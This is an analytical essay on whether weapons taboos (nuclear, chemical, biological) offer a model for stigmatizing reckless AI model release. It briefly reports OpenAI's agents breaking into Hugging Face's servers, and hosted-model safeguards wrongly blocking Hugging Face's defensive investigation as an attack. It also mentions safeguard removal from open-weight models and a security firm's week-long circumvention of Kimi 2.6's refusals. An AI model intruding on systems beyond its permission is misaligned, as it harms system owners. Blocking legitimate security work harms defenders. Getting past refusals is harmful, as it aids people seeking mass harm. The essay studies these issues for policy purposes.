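# Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons taboos as models for stigmatizing reckless AI release

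## What a weapons taboo is, and what reckless AI release means

A weapons taboo is a shared belief that using a certain kind of weapon is wrong, whatever advantage it might bring. The best-known example is the nuclear taboo. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Chemical and biological weapons carry a similar stigma, and governments have gone further by banning their use in treaties. Scholars of international relations study these cases because they involve war, where moral opinion seems especially unlikely to restrain governments.

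An artificial intelligence (AI) model that writes software and answers questions about biology may also help someone who wants to kill many people, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Whether publishing such a model could become as disgraceful as handing out nerve gas depends on what a taboo is and which releases people would want to condemn.

### Norms, taboos and stigma

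A norm is a group's shared standard of right and wrong conduct, whether or not it is law. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) quote a general formula from James Fearon: "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". The moral judgment distinguishes a norm from a habit. Most people carry an umbrella in the rain, but this is only a habit, because nobody thinks worse of a person who prefers to get wet. A norm can also be bad. Slavery rested on norms, since slaveholders and many of their neighbors thought it proper.

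People who break a norm face disapproval. Stigma is the disgrace attached to an object, an act or the people who commit it, and it can attach to some of these without the others. For example, someone may consider a nuclear strike monstrous and still think no worse of the engineer who maintains the warheads.

A taboo is an especially strong prohibition on an act that people see as dangerous, and they obey it without weighing the pros and cons each time. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) defines the nuclear taboo as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons" and adds that the taboo is the belief about nonuse, not the nonuse itself. More than eighty years without a nuclear attack could have several causes, and Tannenwald lists scarcity of bombs, lack of readiness, contingency, deterrence and moral inhibition as possible reasons. Showing that a taboo exists therefore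 requires evidence that people hold the belief, as well as a record of nonuse.

She looks for four marks of a taboo: it is a prohibition, it concerns something dangerous, people expect awful or unknowable consequences if anyone breaks it, and it has a bright line. A bright line is a boundary so simple that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. A small battlefield warhead crosses the nuclear line just as a hydrogen bomb would. MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, mentions military action, economic sanctions and censure at the United Nations as possible penalties for crossing it, but concedes that nobody knows what would really follow. In MacDonald's view, a threat such as Russia's over Ukraine weakens the taboo without breaking it.

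The prohibition is also a taboo partly because people believe it is one. Political and military leaders were already using the word in the early 1950s, when hardly any tradition of nonuse existed. This could be empty rhetoric, since politicians have every reason to sound horrified by the bomb, but Tannenwald also finds evidence in institutions and policy, such as treaties that narrow the occasions for nuclear use and armies that built up conventional alternatives. That is a fair answer, though it makes the argument depend on this further evidence. Even MacDonald, who wants the taboo to hold, describes nuclear weapons as essentially unusable "except in the most extreme cases of last resort". Someone who keeps that exception is still weighing advantages and disadvantages, at least at the margin, so the belief that many people hold may be somewhat weaker than a taboo in the strict sense.

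### Law, deterrence and prudence

A taboo can exist without a law. When Tannenwald wrote in 2005, no treaty explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons. The World Court had found in 1996 that their use was "generally" unlawful, but it declined to decide the case of a state fighting for its survival. A treaty has since filled part of the gap. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), it entered into force in January 2021, and by March 10, 2026, 95 states had signed it and 74 had ratified it. No nuclear-armed state is among them, so the governments that could break the taboo have not accepted the ban as law.

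Deterrence is restraint out of fear of retaliation. It is one kind of prudential restraint, which means not doing something because it would be useless, harmful to oneself or punished, rather than because it is wrong. Suppose a nuclear-armed state is losing a war against an enemy that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, so it has no nuclear retaliation to fear. If its generals still hold back because fallout would drift over their own troops, that is prudence. If the president rejects a nuclear strike because he finds the idea disgraceful, the restraint comes from a norm. If nobody even thinks of proposing a strike, the norm has become something like a taboo.

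In real cases, it is often hard to tell a taboo from self-interest. Realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest, tend to see the taboo as little more than prudence. Even a leader without scruples may respect a norm simply to avoid disgrace. Finnemore and Sikkink propose detecting a norm by looking for people who justify their conduct. When most governments were turning against land mines, the United States kept its mines in South Korea, and American officials took trouble to explain why Korea was special. Without a norm, they would have had nothing to justify. But this method doesn't show whether a norm changes what a government does. The mines stayed in South Korea even though everyone concerned knew of the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore treat the strength of a norm and its effect on conduct as separate questions.

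### How a norm spreads

Norms have a history, and Finnemore and Sikkink divide it into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization.

During emergence, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organization to speak from. They also need words that make people see a familiar practice differently, and they always face an older norm under which that practice is acceptable.

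A norm cascade begins when many actors adopt a norm quickly, partly because others have. Finnemore and Sikkink find that this seldom happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. Their main example is women's suffrage. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states had given women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a land mine ban spread much faster, from about 60 states in May 1997 to 124 by December. The means of persuasion change during a cascade. Governments that have adopted the norm praise and censure those that have not, sometimes backed by sanctions, and the latecomers adopt it because they want legitimacy, the esteem of their peers, or just to belong.

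The one-third figure calls for caution because it comes largely from norms that succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can yet predict where or when a norm will tip. Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose suffers without it, as a ban on mines would have suffered without producers such as France and Britain. The nuclear ban treaty has 74 members, more than a third of the world's states, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

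Internalization is the stage at which people take a norm for granted and build it into institutions and habits. For example, hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote. Much of this happens through professions, because training teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Medical schools, for instance, teach students to put life first. Members of a profession that has absorbed a norm may practice professional refusal, in which people with the needed skills decide, alone or by joint pledge, not to do a kind of work. Such refusal can limit work on weapons, and perhaps on software, without depending entirely on governments.

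Most of this theory concerns states, whereas companies release most AI models. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that campaigns can bypass governments and pressure firms directly, as one did with McDonald's over its clamshell containers, but they treat such cases as exceptions.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement failed even though it shared many organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. One explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from work by Margaret Keck and Sikkink, is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm and when a short chain of causes links the act to the injury. Clear and specific rules also seem to do better than complicated ones. Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a book on the chemical weapons taboo, doubts that the nature of the harm explains much, since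 gas is no more terrible than other weapons that armies still use. If he is right, campaigners have more room to stigmatize something than the harm it does would suggest, but they can be less sure that terrible harm will lead to a stigma.

### What each weapons norm forbids

The weapons taboos cover quite different acts, though people often speak of them as one rule. For AI, the differences matter more than the similarities.

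The nuclear taboo forbids the first use of nuclear weapons but not their possession. Tannenwald contrasts it with the Hindu taboo on eating beef, because nuclear-armed states may own the forbidden object and openly prepare to use it. A separate agreement, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, governs possession. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and commits them to negotiate toward disarmament. Other members may not make or receive the weapons. The treaty also bars the five from transferring theirs "to any recipient whatsoever", according to the text in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

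No group of states has special rights to chemical or biological weapons. The central promise of the chemical convention is that members will never develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or transfer them "to anyone" (*Article I General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The biological convention grew in the opposite direction from the nuclear rules. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only use, and the convention of 1972 added development, production, stockpiling and transfer (*Biological Weapons Convention*, UNODA). NTI, an American organization that works on weapons threats, points out that the 1972 convention's first article does not mention use. At their 1996 review conference, the members closed this gap with a declaration reaffirming that Article I "effectively" prohibits use as well (*Final Document*, Federation of American Scientists).

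| Norm | Use | Development and possession | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear taboo (unwritten) | Bars first use | Tolerates both | Has no rule |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Has no rule | Allows five states to keep weapons, bars other members | Bars the five from giving and other members from receiving |
| Nuclear ban treaty (in force 2021) | Bars use and threats | Bars both | Bars giving and receiving |
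| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bars use, on the members' reading of 1996 | Bars both | Bars transfer to any recipient |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bars use | Bars both | Bars transfer to anyone |

### Releasing a model

A developer can make a model available as open weights or through hosted access. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, published for anyone to download, run and modify. With hosted access, the company keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send in requests and get back answers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which offers its Claude models only as a hosted service, found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them. If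 those people had been running an open model on their own computers, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably no way of noticing the misuse.

Most models, open or hosted, are trained to refuse certain requests. Safeguard removal means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful ones. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open models are "effectively meaningless". Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the usual name for these altered versions. The practice is therefore common, but the count doesn't measure how dangerous the underlying models are, and many of them may be too weak to help anyone do much harm.

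Publishing a model's weights does not kill anyone by itself. Someone else has to download the model, ask it for help and act on the answers, so release looks much more like transferring a weapon than using one. Treaty clauses on transfer fit release surprisingly closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers handing over "control" of a weapon as well as the weapon itself, and it forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes from assisting other states in making one. A developer who publishes weights gives up control to recipients nobody has chosen. Hosted access is closer to assistance, because the company keeps the model, gives help one answer at a time and can stop.

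The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore a closer model for a norm against reckless release than the nuclear taboo, the most famous of these norms. The taboo concerns whoever fires the weapon, while the treaty lets a few states hold nuclear weapons but forbids them to hand those weapons to anyone else. But if Keck and Sikkink are right that short causal chains make strong norms, a norm against reckless release will be harder to build, because a stranger's decisions always come between the developer and the victim.

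AI models are also dual use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The weapons treaties had to address this too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the biological convention lets members divert old stocks to peaceful purposes instead of destroying them. A treaty can permit reactors while banning bombs because they are different objects, but the same AI model file may serve both purposes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, CBS News reports, Hugging Face used open models for its investigation because the safeguards on advanced hosted models had misclassified the work as an attack. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need capable tools too and that openness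 helps people find and repair flaws. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides sell AI products, and there is little evidence yet for either prediction.

### Reckless release

Reckless release means making an AI system available without safeguards that survive release, when the system is known to give serious help towards mass harm or was never tested for this. The definition is narrow because most releases do far more good than harm, and a norm against all of them would condemn a lot of useful work. A developer who wishes nobody harm but runs the risk anyway is still reckless. "Serious help" has to mean more than a determined person could already find without the model, because a looser definition would also cover search engines.

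It is hard to tell whether a model gives such help, because one that talks freely about weapons would not necessarily help someone build them. Mindgard, a company that helps organizations defend their AI systems, spent about a week getting past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and reported that it then produced dangerous information about attacks and weapons. CBS News relays this on Mindgard's word and mentions no check on whether the information was correct.

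Three cases show how the definition works.

The first case is a weak model published openly, such as a small one that a student has trained to summarize news. If anyone has tested it and found nothing worrying, the release is not reckless, even though the model's safeguards could be removed within hours. If nobody has tested it, the definition taken literally would make the student's release reckless, which is absurd. The definition should therefore count comparison as testing. When a model is much less capable than others that experts have already tested and found harmless in this respect, its developer has good grounds for confidence and need not repeat the tests.

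A developer that publishes a capable model untested has no such excuse, because it has reason to suspect that the model might give serious help and has chosen not to find out. The release is still reckless if the model has built-in refusals that users can remove. It is also reckless even if the model later proves harmless, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still driven drunk. One objection is that this standard favors rich companies, since a university group may not be able to pay for careful testing. The objection has some force, but it is a reason to share the cost of tests and does not reduce the risk to other people.

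An AI release can be reckless even if the company keeps the model's weights private. Selling access to a hosted model without safeguards is reckless if the company knows that the model gives serious help toward mass harm, or has never checked. The company can later add safeguards or shut the service down, but neither remedy works for weights that thousands of people have copied. If testing has shown that the model does not give such help, leaving out safeguards against mass harm is not reckless.

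Outsiders would often struggle to apply these verdicts. They can see that a company has published a model's weights, but the company may be the only one that knows whether it tested the model first, what the tests found, and how well the safeguards hold up. There is no comparable doubt about whether a nuclear explosion crosses the line.

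## Setting a weapon apart: chemical weapons and the bright line

In the Second World War, Allied troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some on the Allied side thought it would have been illegitimate to kill them with gas. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) gives this as an example of how illogical the stigma on a weapon can be. If gas is no crueler than fire or shrapnel, its stigma needs some other explanation.

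Richard Price (1995) studies the taboo's history in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* and again in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. He uses genealogy, a method he takes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how a moral rule developed, including the accidents that shaped it, without assuming that the rule exists for the reason people now give for it.

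### From poison to gas

The stigma on poison is much older than chemical warfare, and Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, finds that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on it. Military manuals treated poisoning as a crime rather than a part of soldiering because a poisoner acts secretly and treacherously. Self-interest may also have played a part, since one legal study that Price cites traces the rule to medieval kings, whose rivals often killed them by poisoning their food and drink. When governments met at The Hague in 1899 to write down laws of war, the rule seemed so obvious that delegates banned poison without any real debate.

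The same conference produced a separate declaration against shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Price and Tannenwald explain in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted it largely because they did not expect it to matter. The United States refused to join, and a member of its delegation remarked that some people were inclined to "attach odium" to its position, so gas shells carried a slight stigma before any army had them.

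The declaration did not prevent gas warfare. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders, and Germany argued that this was no more cruel than blowing soldiers to pieces with howitzers. The declaration mentioned only projectiles, so using cylinders arguably did not violate its letter. France and Britain at first forbade their armies to fire certain highly toxic gas shells. The head of the French chemical service claimed in 1919 that France had held these back until Germany broke the letter of the declaration, though Price warns that such postwar accounts should be treated with caution. Because the rule covered only one way of delivering gas, armies could easily dispute what it prohibited. By the end of the war both sides were using gas routinely.

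After the war, the gas lobby did a lot to turn the public against gas by exaggerating what the next generation of it could do. American and British chemical companies wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive in peacetime. In 1921 the New York Times, relying on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline saying that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas repeated such claims, so for some time hardly anyone disputed them, even though gas was easier to defend against than other new weapons. The lobby wanted the claims to persuade governments to prepare for gas warfare, but many people concluded from them that governments should ban it.

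At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode them and proposed a complete ban on first use. The delegates accepted it, partly because they thought it was nothing new, since the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles had already condemned gas. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis for the ban on use in the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Most members declared that the protocol would not bind them toward anyone who broke it, and American chemists helped keep the United States out. Price and Tannenwald think it unlikely that governments would have agreed on any of this without the Hague declaration. Nobody can test that, but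 each conference cited the earlier bans as a reason for its own.

Price and Tannenwald argue that armies often judged gas useful, which counts against the realist explanation that governments gave it up because it was not much use. Price adds that the United States pushed for the bans of the 1920s while admitting that it would "give up a material advantage". He also noticed that opponents of a ban regularly compared gas with high explosives, while people who condemned it as cruel rarely did. The comparison was often fair, but fewer people were willing to make it in public as the years passed.

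### A mark of civilization

The Hague declaration bound its members only in wars among themselves. They regarded themselves as the civilized nations, and giving up gas became part of what civilized nations did. Price and Tannenwald argue that this made gas harder to use between industrial powers and easier to use against everyone else. During the Senate debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race" it fought and force it to use bayonets and shrapnel instead. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and an Italian newspaper had already declared Ethiopia unworthy "of the rank of a civilized nation".

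Other governments kept the same double standard. They ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, according to Price, but when rumors spread in 1936 that the two sides in Spain might use it, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and warn of grave consequences. The taboo protected Europeans first, and some of its strength came from the wish to belong to a club that looked down on outsiders, which makes it an awkward model to imitate.

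### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling had another explanation for why the line held. His book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), treats limits in war as bargains that enemies strike mostly without talking. Each side has to infer the rule from what the other refrains from doing, so complicated rules are hard to convey. "Some gas" would raise many questions, such as whether an army may use gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning, whereas "no gas" needs no explanation and each side can expect the other to think of it too.

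Schelling admits that some of the partial limits might have made sense and many might have favored neither side. But both enemies would have to choose the same one, and if they failed at the first try, they might end up with no limit at all.

Any prohibition that people have to keep without a judge to interpret it works best when it is based on a difference in kind that everyone can see, even if a difference of degree would match the harm better. Such a rule also forbids some harmless or even merciful acts. Hughes's ban drew a clearer line than the experts' proposal, which would have left armies arguing about how many civilians make a large group. A norm against reckless AI release looks more like "some gas", because it depends on what a model can do and how well its developer tested it. A rule against publishing any model weights would be as clear as "no gas", but much too broad.

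A clear line is not enough by itself, because both sides also need a reason to respect it. Schelling gives the Geneva Protocol only modest credit for the restraint in using chemical weapons after 1939. In his account, it offered an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose to, with the threat of retaliation in kind if either broke it.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. Both expected gas warfare and prepared for it, but neither used gas against the other.

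The simplest explanation is fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, concludes that the West would have used gas only if the enemy had used it first. Italy and Japan had gassed weaker opponents, but the Axis governments knew that the Allies had gas too. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, agrees that fear of Allied retaliation influenced the German armed forces, and adds that Germany was short of raw materials and did not have many of its latest agents in usable form when the war began.

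Price and Tannenwald object that deterrence cannot explain why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific. Gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and they say there was no threat of retaliation in kind. This is slightly overstated, since Japan was using gas in China and British planners worried about an attack on India, but by the end of the war Japan could have done little to the United States in return. They also ask why fear of retaliation should have prevented the use of gas when it did not prevent incendiary bombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships, unless people already thought of gas as different from other weapons.

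In their account, the stigma had its main effect before the war. Moral and legal opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, so armies were poorly prepared to use it, and statesmen treated its first use as a momentous step. President Roosevelt was firmly against it. Ordinary soldiers objected less. *Military attitudes on the chemical weapons taboo* draws on a declassified 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, most of whom accepted the rule against first use, though few rejected gas altogether. Up to 91 percent supported using chemical weapons against Japan, including 24 percent who would have used them first and 67 percent who wanted them only for retaliation.

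Legro looks for the cause in organizational culture, his term for a military service's beliefs about the best way to fight. British army officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and involved civilian chemists in their work. The Royal Air Force could have dropped gas, but it preferred explosives and incendiaries and did not want to give up space used for them. Germany's army planned to win by moving fast, and chemical equipment would have jammed its supply lines.

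Accidents provide his best evidence, since an army that wanted to use gas could have treated any of them as an excuse. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo killed and injured several Germans with mustard gas. The German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian harbor of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, many from contaminated air and water, and the Allies tried to cover up the incident. In 1945, Germany was still giving its gas stocks priority for scarce transport to avoid giving the Allies a pretext for using gas. By contrast, the Royal Air Force believed in bombing, and Britain attacked Berlin after German planes bombed London by accident.

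Legro's theory fits all seven of his cases, which cover submarine warfare, bombing and gas, and it does better than the three other theories he considers. But seven cases from one war are not many, and some of his evidence fits deterrence just as well. Halder, for example, seems to have kept quiet about Jaslo because he feared starting gas warfare. Stigma and military culture are also hard to separate. Decades of public disapproval may be one reason why armies never came to favour gas, although complaints about chemists and supply lines have little to do with morality. Fear of retaliation probably governed many of the wartime decisions, but the officers making them already had little wish to use gas, partly because of the stigma.

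Whatever its cause, the nonuse of gas became an argument for the norm. Price relates that at a Senate hearing in 1990, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though nobody there knew why Germany's army had held back. The claim about Hitler is true only of the battlefield, since the Nazis murdered people with gas in the death camps.

### Iraq, and a treaty with inspectors

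Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s and did not admit it until 1988, the last year of the war. Its leaders then claimed to support the general rule against such weapons but said they had a right to protect their homeland. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, said in July that views on the matter differed and that his listeners, after all, were living "on a civilized continent". In May, the UN Security Council had condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war but imposed no sanctions.

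Price and Tannenwald still think the norm had grown stronger, because Iraq never argued, as Germany had in the First World War, that gas was no crueler than other weapons. They also see the diplomacy that followed as evidence of a stronger norm. Several Arab governments opposed a new chemical treaty, objecting that Israel had an undeclared nuclear arsenal and the Western powers were keeping their own weapons of mass destruction. These governments wanted more weapons forbidden and mostly did not defend the use of gas.

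The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which now has 193 members. Inspectors verify the destruction of stockpiles, and approved laboratories can test samples from a battlefield, so a government that denies using gas may have to account for physical evidence. The convention also addressed an old dispute about tear gas. In Vietnam the United States had used riot-control agents and defoliants while maintaining that this was not chemical warfare. The convention lets police use tear gas on a riot but bans armies from using it as "a method of warfare".

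### Syria

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area around Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, calls it the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict in some 25 years, a description that excludes the sect Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. He points out that the Ghouta attack moved governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

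President Bashar al-Assad denied responsibility and blamed the rebels, as Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) recounts. But with the United States threatening air strikes, Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed. In a blog post that October, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, partly because both sides kept denying that they had used chemical weapons.

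That judgment now looks too hopeful, at least about Assad. His forces kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention, and his government concealed part of its program. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the OPCW found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine and Islamic State had used mustard gas, and by January 2026 its investigators had named the perpetrators in seven cases. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which AP (2026) describes as the first such sanction against any member. The suspension was a mild punishment for gassing civilians and came almost eight years after Ghouta.

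Most of the progress since then followed Assad's fall in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets with the new government's help. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs in August. Defence24 notes that 19 of the 26 outstanding questions about Syria's original declaration remain open. By October, Syria had 18 suspects in custody, including senior officers, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Russia, Assad's old ally, has not accepted the findings against him. Its ambassador told the Security Council in September that Moscow still had "reasonable doubts", according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

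### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested the limits of the ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors have repeatedly confirmed the presence there of CS, a tear gas that irritates the eyes and lungs but is not normally lethal. But Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use such gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them.

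In November 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported that two independent laboratories had found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. Ukraine then asked the OPCW about three incidents from that October. In February 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported finding CS, related compounds or breakdown products in all the grenades from dugouts at two positions. Ukraine's next request led to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), dated June 20. The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* lists seven samples from this third round that contained CS, including the remains of a drone.

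These findings establish that someone used tear gas at the front, but not who did. The Moscow Times (2025) noted that the February report blamed neither side. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations* explains that a formal OPCW investigation of alleged use requires a "specific substantiated request" from at least one member. Ukraine had asked for technical assistance instead.

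In November 2026, Ukraine brought its own investigation to the OPCW's annual conference. It covered, among other things, a grenade that a Russian drone had allegedly dropped into a trench in September 2024. OPCW-approved laboratories had confirmed the riot-control agent CS in the samples. Britain told the conference, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, that the OPCW's staff had found that Ukraine's methods met their own standards. Ukraine also claims to have documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russia used munitions with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals. That count comes from one side in the war, and the OPCW has examined only a few of the incidents.

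The United States and Britain have made the more serious charge that Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The United States announced sanctions over the alleged use in June 2024, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Russia denies using any illegal munitions. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated" at the November conference and, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin itself. But in May 2023, a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped grenades with chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers.

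The day after Tarabrin spoke, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW identify those responsible. Britain, which supports Ukraine in the war, said the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since governments signed the convention. It also cited the 2018 nerve agent attack in Britain, the poisonings of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. Russia has rejected the allegations about Navalny too.

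### What a denial proves

In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that governments strengthened the idea that using chemical weapons is aberrant by refusing to acknowledge that they had used them. Finnemore and Sikkink's test for a norm is whether people feel obliged to justify themselves. It partly supports Price, because a government would not bother to hide something that nobody minded.

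But Assad would have had reason to deny using sarin even if he felt no shame, because he had every reason to expect punishment if other governments believed he had used it. Innocent governments also deny such accusations. His denial is therefore evidence that a norm existed among the governments he was worried about. It is not evidence of whether the norm restrained him, and his later attacks suggest that it did not restrain him much.

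The kind of excuse governments give is more informative. Germany defended gas openly, while Iraq endorsed the rule but claimed an exception. Russia could argue that tear gas is humane because police use it on crowds, but instead it accuses Ukraine of the same offense. The convention's wording leaves Russia little choice, but that wording is a product of the norm. In public argument, at least, the prohibition is much stronger than it was a century ago.

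The norm may still be weakening at the front. If even a small fraction of Ukraine's 14,000 cases are genuine, some Russian units treat tear gas as ordinary equipment, despite their diplomats' denials in The Hague. Price is right that a violation does not necessarily invalidate a norm, but other armies could learn from repeated violations that bring little punishment that they need only deny them. After Ghouta, the threat of air strikes made Syria give up most of its declared chemical stockpile within about a year. Russia has faced sanctions and a joint statement over tear gas in Ukraine, and the OPCW has still not named the side that used it, two years after its first laboratory finding.

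## Campaigners against powerful states: the nuclear taboo

Shortly after the war, about 86 percent of Americans polled approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most American leaders saw it as a continuation of the bombing that had already burned Japan's cities. The air raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. President Truman first described the atomic attacks as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities, and argued only two months later that they had saved American lives. According to Tannenwald, the only early protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists.

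Unlike gas, which carried a slight stigma before any army used it, the atomic bomb started with none. The only country that had it was very powerful and wanted to remain free to use it. If powerful states decide which weapons are acceptable, the bomb should have become one of them.

The US Air Force regarded the atomic bomb as a larger version of the bombs it was already dropping on cities. Others compared it with poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second. The Franck report, written by some of the bomb's own scientists in June 1945, had already raised that comparison. American officials feared it, and when reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, worked hard to play them down.

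Tannenwald describes four pathways by which people came to see the bomb as more like poison gas. Societal pressure comes from citizens' movements that make a weapon a political issue and force leaders to respond. In normative power politics, a state condemns a weapon because its rival depends on it. Individual leaders may hold back out of conscience or because they think the weapon is useless. Finally, if a weapon goes unused for long enough, for whatever reason, nonuse can become a convention that people feel obliged to keep.

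### Truman and a new category of weapon

Truman, who had used the bomb, was also the first leader to treat it as different from other weapons. On August 10, 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he saw reports and photographs of the effects and ordered a halt to further atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the bombs under a civilian commission and reserved the decision to use them for the president. He later defended this by saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

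Truman also began an immense nuclear buildup, so he set a precedent for building nuclear weapons as well as for restraint in using them. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Nobody can check this, but it is a useful warning against assuming that the bomb's power made the taboo inevitable.

The United Nations gave the difference a name, "weapons of mass destruction". In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, drafted the phrase and wrote in his memoirs that he was thinking mainly of biological weapons. The UN General Assembly used the same words in its first resolution, in January 1946. In August 1948, the UN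 Commission for Conventional Armaments formally defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect.

This list is strange if weapons are judged by how many people they kill, because it omits incendiary bombs, which had killed as many people in one night in Tokyo as the atomic bomb killed at once in Hiroshima. But the definition put the atomic bomb in the same class as poison, which governments had already condemned. American officials had helped to create the category, and within a few years their successors were trying to have some American weapons excluded from it.

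### The Stockholm petition

In 1950, the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition in Stockholm to ban nuclear weapons. Some 500 million people quickly signed it. Many of them probably could not easily have refused, but the petition also appealed to people well outside the communist countries.

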